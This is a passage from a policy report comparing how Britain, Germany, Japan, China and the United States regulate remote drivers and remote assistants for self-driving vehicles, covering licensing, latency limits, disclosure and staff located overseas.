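A robotaxi company could therefore use its NUICO licence to drive an ordinary recovery truck remotely to a broken-down robotaxi, if it showed that this was safe. A company that delivered ordinary rental cars by driving them remotely would be an ERDO. Most companies testing driverless features without a safety driver would also be ERDOs, because regulators would not yet have authorised those features.

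To get an ERDO licence, a company would have to be of good repute, have enough money, operate within Great Britain and be professionally competent. It would prove its competence with a safety management system, a document that names the people responsible for safety and explains why they are qualified. The safety case would cover the operation itself, including connectivity, training and rest breaks. A duty of candour, backed by criminal penalties, would require the company to give truthful and complete information about safety.

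The regulator would then write the company's duties into its licence. The Law Commission offered a list to choose from, which included:

- taking reasonable care that the connection is suitable, and making sure the vehicle stops safely without it;
- providing suitable workstations, training, health checks, working hours and breaks;
- maintaining and insuring the vehicle;
- checking that the load is secure and that the vehicle is not overloaded;
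- giving information to the police, other road users and the regulator after an incident.

Transport for London thought "reasonable care" was too weak a standard for something as essential as the connection. Developers wanted "reasonable care" to apply to maintenance and loading too, where the draft was stricter. Trilvee warned that a camera or seat sensor for counting passengers might break privacy law.

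Setting duties case by case suits a new technology, because a company moving empty cars at 20 mph does not need the same conditions as one driving lorries. It also relies heavily on the regulator's judgement. Two similar companies could have different duties, and the public would have to read each licence to find out what a company had promised. The regulator could inspect control centres, issue fines and compliance orders, and suspend or withdraw all or part of a licence. Licences would initially last five years.

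Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, did not want the two licences to be so alike. It argued that driving remotely for a whole journey carries different risks from helping a self-driving car for a minute or two. The Law Commission kept the licences separate partly for this reason. If remote driving on its own proved too risky, the government could confine ERDO licences to small trials without affecting robotaxis.

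### What Parliament adopted

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers create the NUICO licence, sets out the sanctions and makes it an offence to mislead regulators. It does not create an ERDO licence. The UK government has said that the Act could cover remote driving that supports a driverless feature, if that feature is engaged at some point in the journey or nobody on board is in control. A robotaxi company's NUICO licence could therefore cover its remote drivers, but a company that remotely delivers ordinary cars could not get a NUICO licence.

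In its December 2025 call for evidence, the UK government suggested three uses for remote driving within a licensed service. A remote driver might, at low speed, move a faulty vehicle to the side of the road or get a vehicle past a situation that advice alone could not resolve. A remote driver might also routinely drive a lorry between a depot and the motorway, where the automated system would take over.

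The document contained thirteen questions about remote assistants and remote drivers, including what training they need, what hours they should work and how many vehicles one assistant may support. It also covered what a company may contract out, though the licence holder would keep ultimate responsibility. These questions cover most of what a licence would have to settle, and the government was still gathering evidence on them almost three years after the advice.

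The agent in Austin was answering a question about whether children might be crossing, which casts doubt on the government's assumption that remote assistance tasks "should not be safety critical" because the automated system keeps final responsibility. Companies will have to stop asking assistants such questions if the licence rules follow this assumption strictly, while a loose interpretation may let assistants do safety-critical work under rules meant for people who supposedly do none.

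Only some of the Act is in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that two sections took effect on 1 January 2026, extending older offences on tampering and vehicle parts to cover self-driving equipment and software. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), an article by a law firm, lists the changes up to 28 July:

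- most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May;
- applications for a pilot of taxi-style and bus-style services opened on 22 May, and the government expected the first passengers before the end of the year;
- rules reserving words such as "self-driving" for authorised or listed vehicles will take effect on 7 January 2027.

A passenger permit lets a company run a taxi-like or bus-like service without some of the usual licences, if the relevant local authorities consent. The permit is separate from a NUICO licence, but officials could use its conditions to regulate the remote staff of a pilot scheme. By the end of July the government had not responded to the evidence on licensing. It had promised another consultation for the second half of 2026, according to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*.

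The government does not appear to have introduced the short-term ban either, and the Law Commission still says its conclusions await a government decision. British law therefore remains about as uncertain as it was in 2023 for a company that only drives cars remotely.

### Technical supervision in Germany

Germany has separate rules for self-driving vehicles and remotely driven vehicles. The KBA, the federal motor transport authority, regards the 2021 law on autonomous driving and the regulation that followed in 2022 as pioneering.

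The 2021 law applies to Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs an operating permit from the KBA, approval from the regional authorities for the area where it will drive, and registration. The keeper must also make sure that a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor has four main duties:

- to assess a manoeuvre when the vehicle requests help, and release it if it is safe;
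- to switch off the autonomous driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary;
- to assess signals about the vehicle's condition and take any safety measures they call for;
- to contact the passengers when the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

All these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, and the law does not fix how many vehicles one person may supervise.

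The 2022 regulation required a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, along with a driving licence and training on the vehicle. An engineering qualification makes sense for someone who has to interpret a fault in an automated system. It is less obviously useful for judging whether a lorry driver is about to pull away, and engineers are expensive to employ around the clock.

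### Germany's regulation on remote driving

The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (StVFernLV; Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) is the German transport ministry's regulation on remotely driven vehicles. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It leaves the rules on autonomous driving unchanged, so a robotaxi company whose staff both approve manoeuvres and steer remotely would probably have to comply with both sets of rules.

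Under the regulation, the remote person is legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are supposed to. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, must follow the rules on driving hours and rest, and may not carry dangerous goods. Both they and their equipment must be in Germany. The other personal requirements are stricter than for an ordinary motorist. A remote driver must:

- be an employee of the vehicle's keeper;
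- be at least 21 and have held a European Union, European Economic Area or Swiss licence for that class of vehicle for three years without a break;
- meet the medical standard for people who carry passengers;
- have no more than three penalty points, whereas an ordinary driver loses their licence at eight;
- complete training on subjects such as delay, motion sickness from screens, and handing over control.

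In Germany, the keeper needs a permit from the KBA for each vehicle, though one application can cover any number of identical vehicles. The keeper then needs the regional authority to approve the operating area. The authority must consult the bodies responsible for the roads, and must grant approval if the area is suitable and the keeper meets the other conditions. It may require a safety driver on board for a time, or ban passengers or goods. In Britain, the Law Commission would have left more to the regulator's discretion.

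The regulation also addresses many of the failures that a driving licence cannot. The keeper must have enough qualified drivers, check their driving regularly, retrain them when the system changes, and tell the authority when one of them leaves. The KBA can demand access to software and algorithms, and must revoke the permit if the keeper withholds important data or gives false information. This rule serves much the same purpose as the duty of candour, but the penalty is the loss of the vehicle's permit.

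The technical annex requires the workstation to stay in one place during driving and to show at least 210 degrees of the view ahead for cars and vans. The workstation must also play sounds from around the vehicle, which the driver cannot turn off. The driver logs in with a personal key and takes a breath test before the shift. Equipment then checks that they are present and attentive. The vehicle must stop safely if they leave the seat or ignore a warning to pay attention.

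Remotely driven vehicles may not exceed 80 km/h, and delay can reduce this further. The time for a picture to reach the screen and the time for a command to reach the vehicle may together take no more than 0.2 seconds. If they take longer, the system calculates a lower speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have travelled in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

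*new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds*

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the vehicle reaches that speed, the system repeats the calculation and lowers the limit to 32 km/h. A brief rise in delay therefore slows the vehicle only a little, but a lasting one slows it almost to walking pace. The 4G test that Goodall described had an average video delay of 183 milliseconds, which would have left only 17 milliseconds of the 0.2 seconds for the command.

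If the vehicle loses a connection it needs, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering others. The regulation allows it to do this with less automation than a self-driving vehicle has. This is a practical answer to the problem Oxbotica raised, but it leaves the KBA to decide how capable the fallback has to be.

### What the rules mean for Vay

Vay started its rental car deliveries in Hamburg under an individual exemption from the ordinary vehicle rules. Authorities can still grant such exemptions until the end of 2026, after which the StVFernLV takes precedence. The regulation replaces exemptions that each region might handle differently with national rules, but companies like Vay still need a separate approval for each area.

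The remote equipment must switch off when a customer takes the wheel or uses the pedals of a delivered car. Many of the requirements concerning passengers, such as signalling to them that remote driving has begun, do not apply to Vay because its cars are empty while a remote driver is in control.

The regulation also requires authorities to limit the car's registration to the approved area. This limit probably applies only while a remote driver is in control, because the regulation defines a remotely driven vehicle as one that a person steers from outside. Read literally, however, it could also stop a customer from driving the rental car to another city.

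Other rules affect the cost of the service. Every car needs a daily check of its warning lights, cameras and sound before it starts work, and a full inspection every six months. These are easier to do when cars are kept in a depot than when they are parked all over a city. Because remote drivers must be employees of the keeper, Vay could not supply drivers to another rental company's fleet unless Vay became the keeper of those cars or the rental company employed the drivers. This rule avoids disputes over contractors that can leave a crash victim without an obvious employer to sue, but it also rules out a business in which one control centre serves many fleets.

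The Bundesministerium für Verkehr wants to learn from the scheme, so each keeper must commission independent research on how its vehicles affect traffic and the people who drive them, and on whether the rules are suitable. Interim reports are due every year and a final one 36 months after registration. For any car registered after November 2027, the final report will be due after the regulation has expired. The ministry will have to decide what comes next using evidence from the first few fleets and interim reports.

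### Japan's permit for driverless services

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has let companies run Level 4 vehicles with no driver under a permit for "specified automated operation". The company applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, with a plan covering the vehicles, route, hours, staff and emergency procedures. The commission consults the transport ministry about the vehicle and local mayors about whether the service would benefit residents. Few countries make local benefit a condition of a safety permit. The condition suits Japan's early projects, many of which serve rural areas that are short of bus drivers.

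The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who may be on board or at a remote monitoring station. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated operation at once if it is not. When the vehicle has stopped, the supervisor handles matters such as police instructions or an approaching ambulance. After a crash, the supervisor must call the emergency services, report to the police and send someone to the scene if necessary.

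In Japan, the supervisor does not need a driving licence, because legally nobody is driving. The company has to train its staff, and the authorities can give it instructions or suspend or revoke its permit. Japan therefore licenses the company rather than the individual, which is nearly the reverse of the German approach to technical supervisors. However, a person who steers a vehicle remotely in a Japanese road trial needs a driver's qualifications.

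The town of Eiheiji received the first permit in May 2023, for small electric carts that travel at about 12 km/h on a 2-kilometre path. One remote supervisor oversaw up to three carts. In October 2023 a cart touched a bicycle parked beside the path. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped for several months while engineers improved the system's recognition of bicycles. The software was supposed to spot the bicycle, and doing so was not among the supervisor's legal duties. A personal licence would therefore have made little difference, but the authorities could insist on a repair because they had the power to halt the service.

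### China's local rules and national standard

Chinese cities began to regulate driverless cars while national traffic law was still written for human drivers. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, let fully automated vehicles run without a driver only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate. If such a vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the police deal with its owner or manager. Wuhan and Beijing brought in their own regulations in 2025.

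Beijing had already used a gradual approach in its test zone. Companies first moved the safety officer from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back, and finally to a remote post. Each step depended on the results of the one before, so the authorities could see how a system performed before they relied on remote staff alone. This process takes longer than approval based on documents, but a regulator does not have to trust a safety case untested on the road.

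China's Ministry of Transport issued trial national guidelines in December 2023, which brought some consistency. A fully automated taxi may use a remote safety officer instead of one on board if the city government agrees and the taxi stays within a designated area. There must be at least one remote officer for every three vehicles. Buses must still have someone on board. Safety officers need training on the automated system and the occupational qualification for their type of transport, such as taxi work.

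This combines both designs, because the city authorises the company's service while the guidelines set conditions for its staff. An inspector can easily check the fixed ratio, but it does not vary with how often the vehicles need help. A company also has to deal with a different authority in each city, and experience in one does not guarantee a permit in another.

In mid-2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was preparing a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems. Such a standard can require a car to stop safely when its system reaches a limit, which makes safety less dependent on a quick response from remote staff. The cities' permits and the transport ministry's guidelines would still cover who those staff are and how many vehicles they look after.

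### The four countries compared

| Country and activity | Who holds the licence or permit | What remote staff need | Limit on supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, driverless journeys (licensing not yet in force) | The NUICO | Undecided for assistants; remote drivers would need at least a driving licence for the vehicle | Undecided |
| Germany, autonomous driving | The vehicle's keeper | Under the 2022 regulation, an engineering or technician's qualification, a driving licence and training | No fixed number |
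| Germany, remote driving | The vehicle's keeper, with separate approval for the area | Employment by the keeper, a minimum age of 21, a licence held for three years, medical fitness, training and no more than three points | One vehicle at a time |
| Japan, driverless services | The company running the service | Training from the company; no driving licence for supervisors | No fixed number; the permit depends on the company's plan |
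| China, fully automated taxis | The company, with the city's agreement | Training and an occupational qualification under national guidelines | Three vehicles per remote safety officer under national guidelines |

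## Rules in the United States

The United States has no national permit for remote operation. A company running robotaxis in several states deals with one federal regulator for its vehicles and with different officials in each state where they drive. This arrangement does not clearly cover remote staff, because they are not part of the vehicle and, if they only advise, may not legally be its driver.

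### The vehicle, the driver and the person at the desk

Federal law covers how manufacturers build vehicles, including how well the brakes work. According to *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*, nobody may sell a vehicle for use on public roads unless its manufacturer certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards or has an exemption from NHTSA. NHTSA can also investigate defects and require recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic rules.

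An automated driving system blurs the division between federal regulation of vehicles and state regulation of drivers, because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's work. Remote assistance blurs it further. NHTSA can act if a car's software accepts dangerous advice, but its vehicle standards have little to do with the training or working hours of the person who gave it. A state can test and license drivers, but its licensing law may not cover a remote assistant who never drives. In the Austin school bus case, the car's acceptance of a wrong answer was a federal matter, while the agent's knowledge of the Texas rule on stop arms was a matter for Texas, if any regulator had authority over it.

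Under federal pre-emption, a state may not set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a different federal standard already covers. States have considerable freedom to regulate remote staff because no federal standard covers them. The limits are less clear for equipment. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that California now requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a visible sign that the automated system is driving. Both are features of the vehicle, so a company could argue that federal law overrides the requirements. That argument would be harder to make against a rule about training.

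This dispute is older than most robotaxi services. Commenting on an earlier set of California rules, the R Street Institute (2018), a think tank that favours limited regulation, warned the state against judging whether companies had followed NHTSA's voluntary guidelines. It argued that this could make the guidelines compulsory and overstep the division of authority set out in them. California has since gone further by requiring a safety case, while NHTSA still only encourages companies to publish a safety self-assessment, which it neither approves nor comments on.

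### Five states in 2020

When Goodall reviewed the law in 2020, 29 states had passed legislation on automated vehicles, but only five addressed remote operation directly. The latest federal guidance mentioned it briefly, in connection with farming and space exploration. The five states had these rules at the time:

| State | Whom the rules covered | Licence | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Someone outside the driver's seat who engaged and monitored a test vehicle, and might also be able to drive it | The proper class for the vehicle | Not specified |
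| Florida | Someone who engaged or monitored an automated vehicle from a remote location | From a United States jurisdiction | In the United States |
| Alabama | Someone not seated in a commercial vehicle who could perform the entire dynamic driving task | Valid licence, jurisdiction not specified | Not specified |
| Vermont | A trained test operator, aged 21 or over, who could take immediate control in person or remotely | The proper class for the vehicle | Not specified |
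| Utah | Someone who operated a vehicle from a position where they could not reach its controls | The proper class for the vehicle | Not specified |

State definitions differed so much that the same job could fall under one state's law and outside another's. A person who watched a robotaxi from an office but could not steer it was a remote human operator in Florida but not a remote driver in Alabama, where the definition required the ability to perform the whole driving task. California's definition did not require the operator to be away from the vehicle, and Goodall noted that it might cover someone in the front passenger seat who switched the system on and set its speed.

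Alabama's law gave the most detail about what happens after a crash. It deemed a remote driver to have consented to blood and urine tests for alcohol and drugs, wherever the driver was located. Police in Alabama would still need someone near the driver to take the samples before the alcohol wore off.

### Older laws that assume somebody is in the car

The other states had only their general motoring laws to apply. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studied those laws in 2014, found that no state's statutes expressly required a driver to be physically inside the vehicle. Some states even count trailers as vehicles, although nobody expects to find a driver in one. But Smith identified seven kinds of rule that are impossible or impractical to follow with nobody on board, which Goodall lists. They concern:

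- unattended vehicles, which a driver may not simply leave on the road;
- abandoned vehicles, which the authorities may remove;
- duties after a crash, such as giving contact details and helping the injured;
- safety belts;
- the driver's view of the road;
- interference with the driver, for example by passengers;
- the driver's control of the vehicle.

Some of these duties are easy to adapt. A remote driver gains nothing from a safety belt, so a legislature can exempt remote drivers without putting anyone at risk. The duty to help the injured is harder, because a remote operator can call an ambulance and speak through the car's loudspeaker but cannot stop someone's bleeding. A legislature has to decide whether a call is enough or the company must also send somebody, as Japan's permit rules sometimes require.

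A 2018 review of 15 states by Trimble and colleagues, which Goodall summarises, found that state laws typically prohibited driving without a licence but did not require every vehicle on the road to have a licensed driver. An empty automated car might therefore have no driver for the state to regulate, and the rules of the road might not apply to it. Trimble and colleagues suggested that states define driving broadly enough to include a person who can switch the automated system on and off remotely.

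### California separates remote drivers from remote assistants

California replaced its definition of a remote operator on 28 April 2026. The state legislature's Assembly Committee on Transportation (2026) called the new rules the most significant update since California first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* divides these operators into two groups, remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver performs all or part of the dynamic driving task in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice in a situation the vehicle cannot manage, or alerts it that it needs to stop safely. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff rules to commercial services.

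The rules for remote drivers resemble those for test drivers who sit in the vehicle. Each remote driver needs a permit from the department and must have held a driving licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years disqualifies a driver, as does fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. The company must explain how it will prevent fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also follow the usual limits on driving hours and join a drug and alcohol testing programme.

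A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence but no permit, and the rules set no standard for their driving record. The company must train, assess and certify assistants for each type of request they handle, and keep a list of who may handle which type. If the Austin incident had happened in California under these rules, investigators could have asked whether the company had certified the agent for questions about school buses.

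The California DMV first proposed individual permits for assistants as well. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the idea after commenters objected that permits exist to help it check driving records, and that assistants do not drive. It added that permits would burden the industry because assistants often join and leave companies. San Francisco supported permits for both groups, according to comments published by its transport agency, SFMTA, and wanted both to be available to police investigating a crash.

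The department was probably right that a clean driving record does not prove much about a person's ability to interpret a video feed. Its point about staff turnover is less convincing, because if assistants change jobs often, a permit is one of the few ways a new employer can find out that the previous one dismissed someone for careless answers.

California's new definitions also leave it unclear when an agent who identifies objects for a car counts as a remote driver. The dynamic driving task includes recognising and classifying objects, and anyone who performs part of that task in real time is a remote driver. Read literally, this might cover an agent who tells a waiting car whether a school bus has its signals on. The department evidently did not intend that, since it describes assistants as giving guidance while the vehicle keeps continuous control. But a company whose agents identified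 objects for a car travelling at 30 mph would find it hard to argue that they were not working in real time, and its agents might then need permits.

California also requires remote assistants to be able to stop the vehicle in its path and keep it there, but still classes them as assistants rather than drivers. In Britain, the Law Commission was told that pressing a button to do this looks very much like braking, which would make the person a driver.

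### What a company must tell the state

A company that wants to run driverless vehicles in California must describe its remote operations in its safety case. The DMV requires the safety case to cover what triggers a request for help, how quickly remote assistants respond, what they can see and how they are trained. The company must also give the average and maximum communication delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and describe how it tested that its operation can cope with that delay. The rules do not set a maximum delay. The DMV reviews the safety case and may bring in outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential.

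This gives the department a good deal of discretion. It can refuse a deployment permit if it is not satisfied that the system is free of "unreasonable risk", which Covington notes the rules do not define. It can also act before an investigation is complete if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the vehicles keep operating as before. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the department used that phrase when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. The ban shows how a state can respond to a weakness in driving software by restricting where the car can go, without regulating the software or changing the car's design.

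A robotaxi company in California must also satisfy the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The new rules did not change the commission's requirements. The new rules may change again. In August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, sued the department over the part that allows driverless heavy lorries, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

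### Deadlines for helping emergency crews

Much of the recent state regulation affects remote staff by governing how companies deal with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Under the California rules, a company must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an area closed because of an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave, the California DMV announced. California will also penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

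None of these rules sets how many people must work in a control centre, but a company with too few will miss the deadlines. The rules are also easy to enforce, because a fire crew knows how long it waited. Their weakness is that they measure how quickly a company responds, not whether its agent sends the car the right way.

California's legislature went into more detail in SB 1246, a bill by Senator Dave Cortese that it sent to Governor Gavin Newsom in 2026. According to CalMatters, the bill would require companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. A power cut or a closed road can stop dozens of cars within minutes, and a link that copes with normal demand may then fail. The bill would also require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold an American licence, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to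 Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, published by the senator's office.

Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that an earlier version of the bill imposed the same requirements on remote assistants and remote drivers, including a California licence, despite the great differences in their work. In the version that reached the governor, the rule on licences and location applied only to remote drivers, who also face the stricter requirement under the department's permits.

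Texas is also tightening its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. New regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Officials will be able to withhold or withdraw a company's licence, but licensing would help with a case like the one in Austin only if they also used it to examine how the company trains the remote staff who assist its cars.

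### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The questions covered how often staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they need, how long signals take to travel and how the companies protect the link from hackers. His office published the findings on 31 March. All seven companies had refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

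They were more open about delay, though not uniformly so:

| Company | One-way delay reported to Markey |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States, 250 for staff overseas |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
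| Aurora and Tesla | Neither an average nor a worst case |

The companies' average latencies ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal rule sets an acceptable level. Markey's office concluded that each company had in effect set its own safety threshold. It cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody had established an equivalent figure for remote assistance.

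That second point limits what we can conclude from the delay figures. Suppose a stationary car sends a question to Motional's staff and the agent takes three seconds to look and answer. The picture is 0.3 seconds old when it arrives and the reply takes 0.08 seconds to reach the car, so the advice is based on the road as it was 3.38 seconds earlier. With Waymo's American delay in both directions, the advice would be 3.3 seconds old. The agent's three seconds account for nearly all of the delay in both cases. Whether a waiting car checks the road again before it moves matters much more than the transmission delay.

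The delay matters when a remote operator has to stop a moving car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during May Mobility's worst-case delay of half a second, before the operator has seen the hazard. The operator's reaction and the return signal take more time. Markey's office argued that every millisecond counts when a car is suddenly in danger, which is true of stopping a moving car but not of most requests from a parked one. A federal limit on delay would therefore have to depend on the task, and would be much stricter for operators who drive or supervise than for those who answer questions.

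Several companies told Markey that their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition if they cannot contact remote staff in time. Markey's office treated this as an admission that the vehicles depend on those staff, though it is also a sensible precaution. The office also noted that a vehicle may need human guidance to reach a safe stopping place, which weakens the precaution.

### Should companies publish how often their staff intervene?

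Markey's office reported the seven refusals without giving the companies' reasons. The industry explained its position in a closely related dispute in California, where companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning every time the automated system was switched off. Manufacturers argued that such counts include routine and precautionary events, take a lot of work to compile and reveal little about safety. The California DMV agreed and now asks for reports of system failures, vehicles that get stuck and hard braking.

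The same reasoning partly applies to remote assistance. Many requests concern whether a delivery lorry is about to leave. A company whose cars often request help might be more careful than one whose cars proceed when uncertain. If newspapers ranked companies by the number of requests, engineers would have a reason to make their cars request help less often, even when they should. Companies may also worry that the figure would show competitors how good their software is and how much their staff cost.

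Companies advertise that their vehicles drive themselves and will prevent crashes caused by human error. Markey's office argued that people cannot judge those claims without knowing how often the vehicles rely on human help, which is one reason to publish the figure. Regulators also need it to tell whether a control centre has enough staff, and to notice when a software update makes a fleet need help twice as often.

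Other federal data have a similar gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pointed out that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate.

California's new reports will not fill this gap either, because they leave out stops that a remote assistant resolves with advice. They count a vehicle as immobilised only if it is stuck in a traffic lane and somebody must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Yet Hubbard's count of Waymo's remote assistance stops in California shows that such figures can become public without obvious harm to the company.

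The objection that a count of requests alone is misleading is a good reason to publish more detailed figures. Requests per thousand miles, the kinds of questions asked, the share of wrong answers and the number of times a car rejected an answer would together show whether a fleet's cars requested help as a precaution or because their software could not interpret the situation. A company could release these figures and still reasonably keep the details of its software secret.

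### Federal action since March 2026

Along with the findings, Markey sent NHTSA a letter asking it to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has since described it as a "cop on the beat". According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Morrison said that NHTSA had responded with investigations, recalls and calls to action when automated cars passed school buses or got in the way of first responders. Those measures deal with particular failures after they happen and do not set a qualification for remote staff or a limit on delay.

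NHTSA has been removing obstacles to vehicles that nobody on board could drive. On 30 July 2026, it cleared Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles with no steering wheel, provided the company also gets state and local approval. A rule NHTSA had proposed a month earlier, which would allow robotaxis without brake pedals, was still pending at the time. Morrison argued that the people who wrote most of the standards decades ago could not have imagined a vehicle that drives itself. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises without detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely.

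These exemptions make remote staff more important. If an ordinary car with self-driving equipment gets stuck, a police officer or technician can get in and drive it away. A vehicle without a steering wheel needs a tow truck, a special override or remote help. Makers of such vehicles told California that they might be unable to let emergency officials move them, and the state now requires this only for vehicles with an override system.

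NHTSA can also examine a company's remote operation when the company applies for an exemption, as it did when it accepted a remote operator as the fallback for Nuro's delivery vehicle. It could ask every applicant how remote staff would move a stranded vehicle and what happens when the connection fails. But this would reach only companies that need an exemption. Waymo, which has by far the most remote assistance to examine, doesn't need one for its converted passenger cars because they still have steering wheels.

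Members of Congress have proposed broader rules. Markey promised a bill setting standards for where remote staff work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report, but he was still working on it when the findings came out (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders, driving through crime scenes and backing up junctions (Pho, 2026). Mullin's proposal focuses on how the vehicles behave on the street, whereas Markey's would regulate the control centre directly. Both were still proposals and imposed no duties.

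### A national standard or state rules

The practical argument for a national standard is that one control centre can serve cars in many states. An agent may help a car in Phoenix and another in Austin within a minute, and a lorry may cross a state line during a trip. In 2024 California considered requiring all remote staff to work inside the state. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, objected that this had no apparent safety benefit and could deter companies based elsewhere. If ten states had adopted the same rule, a company operating in all of them would have needed a control centre in each.

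Some questions also have the same answer in every state. There is little sense, for example, in fifty states separately testing the delay at which a remote driver starts to lose control of a car. Companies now file overlapping reports with NHTSA and the states, whereas a federal regulator could collect comparable figures from every company. The federal government is already involved in regulating driving through its limits on lorry drivers' hours, which California has extended to people who drive lorries remotely.

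Supporters of state rules can reply that traffic law is local. An agent who decides whether a car may pass a school bus needs to know that state's law, and a single federal exam would be a poor test of fifty sets of rules. State and city officials also have to respond when an automated vehicle blocks a fire engine. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving without waiting for Congress. In a state that did nothing, however, a company's remote staff would have had no federal standard to meet.

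Much of the disagreement is about how a federal standard would affect state rules. Under a federal minimum, California could keep its permits for remote drivers and other states would get a basic level of protection, but companies would still face the differing state requirements they complain about. If federal law replaced the state rules, companies would have one set of requirements, but a weak standard would leave California less protected than it is now. Replacing state rules is easier to defend for technical limits, such as those on delay, than for training in local traffic law.

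The Reason Foundation raises a different objection to both federal and state rules. It wants regulators to specify the result a company must achieve and let the company choose the method, an approach it notes federal policy has favoured since the 1990s. California's 30-second deadline for answering first responders is a rule of this kind. A similar rule for remote assistance would have to set an acceptable rate of wrong answers, and no regulator can do that sensibly until companies disclose how many requests for help their cars send and how often staff answer them incorrectly.

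## Remote operators in another country

A remote operator needs a good connection more than a particular address, so a company can put its control centre wherever staff cost least. People who argue about this often run four questions together:

- whether the law permits the operator to work abroad;
- whether a foreign driving licence is good enough;
- whether distance makes the work less safe;
- whether a court, regulator or police force can reach the operator when something goes wrong.

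A country can accept foreign driving licences without allowing remote driving from abroad. Germany lets a remote driver hold a Swiss licence but requires the driver to work in Germany. Its government evidently trusts some foreign driving tests but still wants the driver within its jurisdiction.

### What Waymo disclosed

Senator Markey raised the subject of overseas operators on 3 February 2026, in letters asking seven companies about their remote staff. He wrote that overseas centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the next day, he questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who confirmed that some of the company's remote assistants were in the Philippines.

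Peña said that Waymo's remote workers in the Philippines give guidance and do not drive. Senator Markey replied that "having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue", according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). The Blaze's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* reports that he also objected to the jobs going abroad.

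Members of both parties were concerned about foreign-based operators. Carter (2026), a Republican House member, asked the Transportation Department to investigate them, and the department said it would respond, The Star reported.

In a letter of 17 February, which Markey's office published, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of the company's assistants worked in two Philippine cities and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Outside vendors oversaw the Philippine staff, whom Waymo also supervised directly.

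Waymo keeps its Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and the police, entirely in the United States. That team also has the tool that comes closest to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a fast lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the other six companies uses assistants abroad. Aurora's assistants are in Texas and Pennsylvania, and May Mobility's are in Michigan. Companies can therefore staff the role domestically, though these companies run much smaller services than Waymo.

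### What a licence proves

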